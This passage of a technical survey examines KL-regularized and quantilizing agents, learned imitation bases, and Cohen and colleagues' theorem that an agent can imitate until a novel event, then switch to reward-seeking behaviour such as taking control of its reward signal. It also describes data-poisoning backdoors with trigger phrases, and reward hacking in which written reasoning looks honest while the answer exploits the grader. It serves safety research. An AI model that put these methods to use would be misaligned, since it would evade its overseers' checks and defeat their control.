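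Other training objectives penalize invention more directly. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed as an open question what statistical guarantees are possible for imitating people. They considered training a second system to tell the imitator's answers from a person's, and rewarding the imitator for fooling it. This penalizes answers that no person would give, if the second system can recognize them. They warned that if the second system understood grammar but not content, the imitator would learn only to be grammatical. Rare inventions are also hard to penalize, because an answer that the imitator gives once in 100,000 attempts seldom comes up in training.

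Errors are also likely to be larger in situations that the record doesn't cover. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to expert demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. In each state, the network predicted a bell curve over possible actions. The curve's width shrank almost to zero in states far from the demonstrations, so the model put nearly all its probability on a very narrow range of actions without data to support them.

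Suppose the expert's actions in such a state would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the model predicts a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The model then makes actions near 2 about 74 times too likely. A KL penalty also keeps the agent close to the model's prediction, even where that prediction is poor. Rudner and colleagues got better results with a Gaussian process, a type of model whose predicted spread widens away from the data. A wide spread reflects the lack of evidence more accurately, but it gives some probability to many actions the expert would never take, which an optimizer can exploit.

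### How many demonstrations a firm would need

Better training methods can't remove the limit set by the size of the record. If each demonstration independently has a probability p of being harmful, n demonstrations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the record is harmless, the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a collection meet some criterion, uses the same reasoning at 90 per cent confidence, where the limit is 2.3/n.

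The observed frequency of harm in such a record is zero, which is a poor estimate for rare events. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with probability 0.005, which fails to appear in 1,000 trials about 0.7 per cent of the time. An event with probability 1 in 100,000 fails to appear in 10,000 trials about 90 per cent of the time.

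The exact number of harmless demonstrations needed is log(0.05)/log(1 − p), which is about 300,000 for the running example's p of 1 in 100,000. If one demonstration is one trader's day, a firm with 100 traders needs about 12 years to collect them.

Even then, traders whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 have only a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record. On average they cause three crashes in 300,000 days. After three crashes, the 95 per cent limit on their rate is about 2.6 in 100,000, so the quantilizer's limit at q = 0.01 is 2.6 rather than 1. After a million days and ten crashes, the 95 per cent limit is about 1.7 in 100,000. A firm therefore has to observe several of the crashes it wants to avoid before its limit gets close to the true rate.

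More generally, to keep a quantilizer's expected cost below r on the strength of a harmless record, designers need

n ≈ 3M/(qr)

In the example, 30,000 demonstrations would be enough to keep expected cost below 1 at q = 0.1. Halving q doubles the number needed. The formula also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, which is doubtful for traders working in the same market on the same days. Data from twelve calm years are weak evidence about a panic, even if many people were trading.

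The record bounds only the demonstrator's rate of harm, and the learned base may have a higher one. Designers can test the learned base directly by drawing 300,000 samples from it and checking them all for harm. If they find none, they have a bound on E_B[c] that they can divide by q without knowing how far the model is from the demonstrator. But they have to recognize every harmful action in the sample, so the guarantee no longer covers harms that nobody has thought of.

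### Pretrained language models as bases

Researchers have started to measure rare harms in language models this way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained chat models. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3 per cent. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests, Olmo-3-7B to 17.9 per cent, and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, to 99.5 per cent.

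A harmful answer that turns up about once in 10,000 samples is hardly noticeable in ordinary use. If it has the top proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives it about once in 100 attempts, and one with q = 0.0001 gives it every time. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and even a small rate of false alarms would inflate the totals over so many samples. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the other figures.

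Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The quantilizer's bound depends on the base's expected cost in the situation where the agent acts, so a low estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

A pretrained model that has had no safety training raises an additional problem, because it learns to predict text by everyone whose writing is in its training data, including people who write scams and threats. Even a perfect model of all these writers would imitate a demonstrator whom nobody has reason to trust. Designers can use a prompt to indicate that a careful professional is writing, but they then rely on the model to infer correctly what such a person would write.

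*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on pretrained models and the two Claude chat models built on them. Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and measured how likely each request was to elicit the instructions. Many requests had a low but non-zero probability of success. The highest probability in a batch grew predictably with batch size, so they could use 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. If designers use a forecast that is ten times too low, their limit for the quantilizer will also be ten times too low.

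Probabilities below 1 in 100,000 are harder to measure, because ordinary sampling rarely produces the event. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make a chosen event more common. They then sampled from the altered model and weighted each sample by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one, which let them estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so much sampling. For long outputs, a few samples can dominate the estimate, because the ratios multiply from token to token.

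For a quantilizer, overestimating the base's harm is better than underestimating it, because an overestimate only loosens the bound, while an estimate of zero gives a false bound. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model produce a particular token. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombined the model's internal activations, tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits of catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer overestimates.

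All of these methods estimate what a model does. They don't show whether people do the same thing less often, so they can't establish the one-sided condition. To check that condition for a rare action, designers also need to know how often people take it, and the 3/n limit applies to any human record they use.

### Small amounts of corrupted data

A learned base can be accurate on average and still be completely wrong in a few situations. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but the attack failed with 100.

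The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. That model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. Gibberish is a mild harm, but Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests and included some poisoned examples. The model learned to comply when a request ended with the trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

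If a trigger appears in one situation in a million, a model can behave entirely wrongly after it and still have an average error of only one in a million. Designers who test the model on ordinary text are unlikely to notice, because the trigger almost never appears there. But an attacker who knows the trigger can place it on a web page the agent will read. The learned base then favours a harmful action, so even an agent with q = 1, which only copies its base, will take it.

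Further training on clean data can weaken such a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, the effect faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training, and designers who don't know about the attack can't find that out.

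## How an optimizer exploits a learned imitator's uncertainty

Errors in a learned base usually shrink as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues proved in a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that one kind of ideal learner can leave an agent something to exploit even after a long record. Their two-outcome counterexample showed only that an agent can be close to a model and far from the demonstrator. Their main theorem describes how this could happen. A careful learner has to keep some probability on things the demonstrator would never do, because it can't rule them out in situations that have not come up yet. An agent seeking reward can then concentrate on those things.

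### Predicting with every program

The ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It is Bayesian updating with every program a computer could run as a candidate model. Each program reads the history so far and outputs the next symbol, possibly using random bits. A program of ℓ bits has a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ), so a program 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. No computer can calculate the learner's averaged prediction exactly, but approximations approach it as computing time grows.

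The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The number 2^40 has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical 13-digit number has no description much shorter than its digits. The complexity of an event is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the histories in which it has happened.

This learner is excellent by the standard that ordinary training uses, the divergence KL(demonstrator‖base). If a program of K(D) bits can compute the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned base gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−K(D)) times the demonstrator's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the divergence over a lifetime is at most about 0.69 × K(D) nats. For a demonstrator of 10,000 bits, that is about 6,900 nats, which is almost nothing per action over billions of actions. But the inequality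 doesn't limit the agent's divergence from the demonstrator.

### A copy that waits

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent with one long life. Trusted people choose its first k actions, and the learner is conditioned on that record. The agent then tries to maximize the expected value of a utility function U, which lies between 0 and 1, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the learned base over the rest of its life. The limit must hold whatever the agent observes.

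Now take an event E that has never happened before, such as a stock index closing above 10,000 for the first time. For every program in the learner's set, there is a modified copy with these instructions: until E happens, do what the original does; after E, search for a policy with an expected utility above some target v, and follow it. The copy needs extra code to recognize E, to compute U, to state the target, and to run the search. Call the total extra length Δ bits. Then

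prior(copy) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × prior(original)

Before E, a copy and its original make identical predictions, so Bayesian updating multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the ratio between them never changes. By contrast, an ordinary mistaken model that gives the harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000 loses nearly all its posterior probability after a million harmless actions.

The originals' posterior probabilities sum to 1, so the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ). When E happens, all of them begin to follow the same reward-seeking policy. Write P for that policy and B for the learned base. For every sequence of actions a from then on,

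B(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × P(a)

The logarithm of P(a)/B(a) is therefore never more than Δ ln 2, and neither is its average, so

KL(P‖B) ≤ 0.69 × Δ nats

(The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the proof supports multiplying by it, so the printed limit is looser.) If Δ is 1,000 bits, the agent can permanently abandon the demonstrator's behaviour while diverging from the base by a total of 693 nats. Most of that divergence occurs when the agent switches, because after it has taken a few actions that only the copies predicted, the base gives the copies more weight and begins to predict the agent's later actions.

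The agent can wait for E without using any of its KL budget, because it imitates the base until then. It also doesn't have to find P itself. If the budget is large enough to allow P, the best policy within the budget scores at least as well as P, and therefore also comes close to the maximum.

A penalty works no better than a budget if the agent runs for long enough. With a penalty of weight β, switching benefits the agent if it adds more than 0.69 × βΔ to total reward. For β = 0.05 and Δ = 1,000, this threshold is about 35 units of reward. If switching adds 0.1 per step, the agent reaches the threshold after about 350 steps, and any reward the switch adds after that is a net gain.

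Nothing in the theorem refers to harm. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that any policy with close to the maximum utility is unacceptably risky, for instance because the surest way to get maximal reward permanently is to take control of the reward signal and keep people from interfering. Marklund and colleagues list staying close to a base policy as one way to prevent a faulty reward from leading to catastrophe. The base in their Goldilocks' Law is a uniform distribution over the best policies available to an agent with no information, which doesn't have to be learned from data. Their practical example, keeping language models close to their pretrained versions, does use a learned base.

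### Why more data barely helps

A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Once the index has closed above 10,000 in the training data, a copy triggered by that event has made a wrong prediction and lost its probability. The next copy must be triggered by a different event. If the remaining events were much more complex, Δ would grow and designers could safely allow a larger KL budget.

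Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the triple logarithm of the time elapsed. The proof uses the event "the present step is number T", which has never happened before step T. However late it gets, there are always later step numbers that are simple to describe.

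A rough count suggests that those numbers fall within the agent's lifetime, so the result may not be harmless. There is a power of two between any step t and step 2t, and specifying it takes about log₂ log₂ t bits, plus a little overhead. The log₂ log₂ t term is 4.3 bits after a million steps and 5.3 after a trillion, so a record a million times longer raises the penalty for switching by about one bit, or 0.69 nats.

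Another part of Δ can also grow with the history. The search in each copy stops when it finds a policy that scores above its target, and for technical reasons the copy stores the target multiplied by the probability that the learner gave to the whole history. For a long history this product is tiny. Cohen and colleagues point out that designers of such a copy can choose a target that makes the product simple, if they give up some utility, and they treat the theorem as independent of the amount of data apart from the complexity of E. More exactly, the stored number has to be right only to within a small tolerance, so its length grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length. A trillion bits of surprising observations would add only about 40 bits for the exponent and a few more for precision.

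Cohen and colleagues compare the proposition with the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A derivation for ratio caps

The theorem concerns KL divergence, but the inequality in its proof, B(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) × P(a), holds for every sequence of actions, not just on average. The derivation below starts from that inequality and does not appear in the paper.

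Rearranging the inequality gives P(a)/B(a) ≤ 2^Δ, so the reward-seeking policy P satisfies a ratio cap of 2^Δ. An agent with a cap that large can switch with certainty. An agent with a smaller cap C can follow P with probability about C/2^Δ and copy the base the rest of the time. The table compares a ratio cap of 100 over the agent's whole remaining life with a KL budget of log 100, assuming the base gives the switch exactly its guaranteed minimum probability.

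| Extra program length Δ (bits) | Minimum share of the base | KL cost of a certain switch (nats) | Highest probability of switching, cap of 100 | Highest probability of switching, KL budget log 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6.9 | 9.8% | 75% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 13.9 | 0.0095% | 38% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 20.8 | 0.000009% | 25% |
| 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 69 | negligible | 7% |
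| 1,000 | 1 in 10^301 | 693 | negligible | 0.7% |

Each extra bit of program length halves the limit under the ratio cap, while the KL limit falls only in proportion to 1/Δ. So the construction defeats a ratio cap in principle but adds little harm under a modest one. With a crash cost of 1,000, the copies add at most 98 to the quantilizer's expected cost at Δ = 10 and at most 0.095 at Δ = 20, compared with a limit of 1 for an exact base.

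This reassurance is weaker for an agent that quantilizes afresh at every step, because the caps multiply. With q = 0.5, after 30 steps the agent can make an outcome up to 2^30 times as likely as it is under the base. Also, 2^(−Δ) is only a lower bound. The learned base contains copies for many events and goals, along with its other errors, and Theorem 1 gives no upper bound on their combined share.

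### From all programs to neural networks

Cohen and colleagues name as the main limitation of their negative results that nobody runs Solomonoff induction. They reply that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. This argument extrapolates from a limiting case, which real systems may approach in some respects but not others.

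The proof requires the learner's set to contain, for each model, a version with a switch added. It fails for a learner that considers only three kinds of trader, because that set has no such versions. But theorems used to protect an agent usually assume realizability, meaning that the set contains the true model, and a set rich enough to include a real trader will be hard to keep free of these versions. Real traders do change their behaviour when certain things happen for the first time, and they make plans in pursuit of goals. A prior that heavily penalized switches would also make the learner worse at predicting people.

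Program length is harder to deal with because it depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters all lengths by at most a constant, which mathematicians studying long-run behaviour can ignore. A designer with a KL budget of 20 nats can't ignore it, because 20 nats allows only 29 bits of extra program and the constant could be thousands of bits. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as small, consisting of a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but no ordinary language could express that in 29 bits. The theorem is more relevant when the budget for the agent's whole lifetime is large. An average of 0.01 nats per token over a million tokens comes to 10,000 nats, enough for about 1.8 kilobytes of extra code. The extra program could also be much shorter than it seems, since a good model of a human trader may already contain a planning routine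 that the copy can reuse.

The clock argument doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh with a limited memory, because the chatbot never observes that it has reached step 2^40. But it does encounter new dates, names and products, and any of these could serve as the event.

The evidence is mixed on whether trained networks reserve probability in this way. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models switched behaviour at a trigger, but their training data had taught them to. Rudner and colleagues' networks made predictions that were too narrow in unfamiliar states, which is the opposite error.

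### The teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues ran their own test in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that was then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral, without further training, also served as the learned base.

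They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it did not work. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They discarded one of the four runs at 10 nats because that agent learned to earn much less reward than the others, and kept all three runs at 20 nats.

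The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tends to draw an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty replies use so few tokens that many fit into an episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish the pattern. Mixtral then assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies, which again drew on the budget essentially only once. With 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

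GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. Each cell shows the share of comparisons won by the agent named first, then the share won by the other agent, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| Budget 10 against base | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
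| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episode without changing the total KL budget, the average KL per token fell, but silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. This confirms that an agent's behaviour can change completely even when the average KL per token is low.

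Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not test one step of their argument. The theorem depends on near-optimal policies being simple because they are optimal, since "maximize this reward" is a short instruction even if the resulting behaviour is intricate. Silence was probably optimal for this reward, but it is simple regardless of the reward. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small penalty, but not that it can do the same with an elaborate plan.

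The learned base, Mixtral, may not have been at fault. Cohen and colleagues argue that it was. If an agent can always fall silent within a budget of 10 nats, Mixtral must give silence a probability of at least 1 in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student. The argument is reasonable but loose, because the budget-10 agent was only moderately successful. For an agent that falls silent half the time, the same inequality requires a probability of only about 1 in 2 billion. Mixtral's training text may also include damaged transcripts with blank turns, in which case it may have predicted its data quite well.

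A KL-limited agent can collapse into one behaviour even if its base policy matches the demonstrator exactly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) showed that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the objective itself favours distributions with little diversity, whichever algorithm optimizes it. The collapse into silence is therefore weak evidence about the learner's uncertainty. A sharper test would fit an imitator to the output of a demonstrator whose probabilities are known, such as another language model, and compare an agent KL-limited to the imitator with one KL-limited to the demonstrator.

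### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published that test, or repeated the teacher experiment with a newer base model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized to a predictive base model. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers now sometimes omit the KL penalty, and cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo. The KL guarantee doesn't apply to models trained without the penalty.

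Where developers do use a penalty, the results vary a good deal. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with a grader that a program could fool by defining its own test function. Without a penalty, 49.8 per cent of answers exploited the grader under the training prompt, and 53.6 per cent did so under a prompt that forbade it. A penalty on KL divergence from the initial model reduced both figures to zero, but it also removed most of the benefit of training. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0 to only 40.7 per cent, compared with 45.4 per cent without the penalty.

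KL regularization succeeded here, though in a setting that suits it. Each answer is short and can be rewarded only once, so an exploit has no long run of later rewards to offset the penalty for switching to it. The experimenters did better still by applying the penalty under the model's default prompt instead of the training prompt, which gave 44.2 per cent accuracy with exploits in 0.2 per cent of answers. No theorem covers this variant, but the result suggests that the prompt under which designers measure the divergence can matter as much as how tightly they limit it.

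*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found that, with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with KL regularization did much better than one trained without it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit when training Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter model. It tested four KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting policies gamed the training judge in much the same way.

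Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that open models still learned to exploit their graders with a KL penalty in place. The penalty changed the models' written reasoning, which described an honest attempt to solve the problem while the answer contained the exploit. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* had similarly guessed that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence and does little to restrain long-term plans. If that is right, a penalty could make exploits harder to notice, because the surrounding text would still look normal.

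These experiments support the idea that an optimizer amplifies what its base already makes possible. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews related evidence from reasoning tasks, where models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when each gets many. Training made rare successes common, and it can do the same to rare exploits. A KL penalty does not protect against exploits the base already favours. If a grader gives full marks to both honest and exploitative answers, the penalized optimum multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the base. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that KL "is not a free defense". In one of its settings, training without a penalty would have suppressed the exploits, and a strong penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from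 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

None of this is direct evidence about the waiting strategy in the theorem, which would require an agent that plans over a long life, recognizes when a situation is new, and finds it worthwhile to hold back until one arises. Cohen and colleagues said that both the base model and the training in their own experiment were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

### Tasks the demonstrator could not do

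In forum replies to Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases, an optimizer searches for the largest effect within a small permitted distance. The reader wondered whether a remedy used for images, checking the output at several scales, might also work here. Each token would have to look normal, and so would a summary of the lesson. With a single base model, the extra check adds nothing, because the KL divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the full texts. It could help if designers trained a separate model on summaries and that model assigned a silent lesson low probability.

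Other replies questioned the aim of staying close to a demonstrator. A person can judge that an AI has won a chess game or cured malaria, and reward it, even if no person would have taken many of the steps. On this view, people can judge outcomes they could not achieve themselves, so an agent tied to human behaviour gives up much of what makes it worth building. Cohen and colleagues largely agree. They expect their approach to allow performance only somewhat above the human level, and the same limit applies to their proposed repair, an imitator that asks for help when its candidate models disagree.

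## Imitators that ask for help when their models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2022) introduces an imitator that has no proxy utility to increase and tries only to act as the demonstrator would. The demonstrator must be available to choose an action whenever the imitator asks. An ordinary Bayesian learner averages its candidate models' predictions, so a mistaken model with a small weight can still make a harmful action more likely. This imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any model it consults gives an action, so adding a mistaken model can make an action less likely but not more likely.

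### Choosing an action

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. At every step it does the following:

1. Update the models' posterior weights using the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far. The imitator's own actions don't count, because they are no evidence about the demonstrator.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. These models form the *top set*.
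3. Give each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Designers set α between 0 and 1. The top set never holds more than 1/α models, because the model in nth place has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

Suppose there are three models of a trader who either buys or sells.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of buying | Probability of selling |
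|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.2, the top set includes model A. It also includes model B, because B has a third of the combined weight of A and B. Model C has only a tenth of the total weight, so the imitator ignores it. The lowest probabilities that A or B assigns are 0.7 for buying and 0.1 for selling, which leaves a 0.2 chance that the imitator asks for help.

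If B is the correct model, the trader's answers raise the total probability of buying to 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, which is 1.2 times the trader's own rate. In general, when the true model is in the top set, every action is at most 1 + p times as likely as under the demonstrator, where p is the probability of asking.

Suppose the imitator asks and the trader sells. The weights of A, B and C become 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35, and all three models are now in the top set. This single surprising sale makes the imitator much more likely to ask. It now buys with probability 0.2, sells with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7.

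The method fails if the true model is outside the top set. If C had been correct at the start, the imitator would have bought 74 per cent of the time, while the trader buys only 20 per cent.

### Keeping the true model in the top set

Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least

1 − α/w

This is because the inverse of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average as evidence comes in. A non-negative quantity that doesn't rise on average has a chance of at most α/w of ever climbing from 1/w to 1/α. Until the inverse reaches 1/α, the true model's weight is above α, which is enough to keep it in the top set because all the weights sum to 1.

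If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the imitator runs. In the three-model example, treating C's weight of 0.1 as its prior gives a limit of 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering α to 0.001 would reduce the limit to 1 per cent. But a smaller α lets more models into the top set, and any one of them can make the imitator ask for help.

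### How often it asks

Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues proved that the cubes of these probabilities, added up over unlimited time, have an expected total of at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

Because the total is finite, the imitator asks less often over time, but it may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and 63,000 times in its first billion. The proof uses cubes because it first bounds the squared disagreement between models on the demonstrator's choices that the imitator sees. The imitator sees such a choice only when it asks, which adds another factor of θ.

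Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the answer is yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 unknown probabilities give 3^12 = 531,441 models, one of which is correct. A client quits if the recommendations make some other set of tastes more than 100 times as likely as the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time a recommended restaurant lacks one.

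With α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Only about 12,300 of those steps needed a recommendation, and it asked on about 4 per cent of them. This setting is very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the most probable model gave a certain combination of answers a probability of 22 per cent, but the imitator used 11 per cent because a model with only one four-millionth as much weight was still in the top set.

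There are 17 possible actions (16 combinations of answers, plus doing nothing), so the theorem's limit on the summed cubes is

17 × 10^42 × 12,754,596 ≈ 2 × 10^50

Each probability is at most 1, so the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem gives no useful bound for runs shorter than about 10^50 steps, and designers can't use it to plan how much of the demonstrator's time they will need. The bound is this large almost entirely because of α³. Cohen and colleagues used a roundabout argument to prove it and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

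The experiment suggests that the imitator can do far better than its theorem guarantees, but it tested an easy case. The correct model was on the list, all the models had the same simple form, and each recommendation gave evidence about four of the unknown probabilities.

The limit on the probability of losing the true model is far more informative. In the travel agency it is 10^−14 × 531,441, or about 5 in a billion. The designers could have raised α to 10^−8 and kept this limit at about 0.5 per cent, although the limit on the summed cubes would still have been about 2 × 10^32.

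### What happens to rare events

Each step can multiply the probability of a course of events by at most 1 + θ, so a whole run can multiply it by at most the product of these factors. If the probabilities of asking added up to no more than 0.1 on every possible course of events, no event could become more than about 1.11 times as likely as it is under the demonstrator.

The theorem on asking doesn't give such a limit. It covers only the average over courses of events, and a rare disaster might happen mainly on those where the imitator asks unusually often. Cohen and colleagues therefore proved something weaker. Let p be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the demonstrator chose every action, and let s be the limit on the summed cubes. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model still in the top set, is at most

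t²s/(27W³), where W is the solution of We^W = (t²s/(27p))^(1/3)

This bound shrinks towards zero as p does, but only polylogarithmically, in proportion to a negative power of log(1/p). For an imitator that has two actions, gives the true model a prior probability of one half, uses α = 0.005 and runs for 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about 1 in 10^43,000. In the travel agency, that probability would have to be less than 1 divided by a number with about 27 billion billion digits. The crash in the running example has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous.

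The theorem still has value in principle, because it holds even if the environment never restarts and the maximum harm is unknown. A companion theorem bounds the imitator's total KL divergence from the demonstrator by an amount that grows as t^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero. But the 17-sale example showed that this average can be tiny even when a crash is certain.

Participants in the forum discussion of this work discussed whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a small fixed factor of the demonstrator's. Michael Cohen thought it could but hadn't proved it, and was 75 per cent confident that the weakness was in the proof rather than the algorithm.

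### Using the imitator as a base

The most useful part of the theory is the inequality behind these theorems. Write B(a) for the probability with which the imitator itself takes action a, leaving out what happens when it asks, and D(a) for the demonstrator's probability. B(a) is the lowest probability in the top set, so as long as the true model is in that set,

B(a) ≤ D(a) for every action a

This is the strictest form of the one-sided condition for a learned base, so any KL limit or ratio cap relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper on learned bases therefore proposes the imitator as the base for a KL limit. The paper doesn't discuss ratio caps, but in the running example a quantilizer with q = 0.01 using this base has a limit of 1, the same as with an exact base.

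The limit must also allow for the chance, at most α/w, that the true model has left the top set. For an agent making one decision after learning from a record, this adds at most α/w times the largest possible cost to the limit. With α/w = 0.001 and a largest cost of 1,000, the limit rises from 1 to 2. Unlike an error in an ordinary learned base, this term isn't divided by q, but it can be infinite if costs have no maximum.

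The construction also blocks copies that imitate the demonstrator until some new event and then pursue reward. A copy with too little weight has no effect, and a copy in the top set can only lower the probabilities of other actions. When the event occurs, such a copy can at most make the agent ask for help. The demonstrator then does something the copy didn't predict, and the copy loses most or all of its weight.

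The drawback is that the base's probabilities may add up to much less than 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can tolerate a large shortfall on a single decision, because it needs only 1 per cent of the base's probability to choose from. If the models agree on only 0.5 per cent, it can act at most half the time and has to ask for help otherwise. But the shortfall accumulates over many steps. If the models leave 1 per cent unassigned at each of 1,000 steps, runs completed without asking for help have a total probability of only 0.004 per cent. A quantilizer over whole runs with the same q could then finish unaided at most 0.43 per cent of the time.

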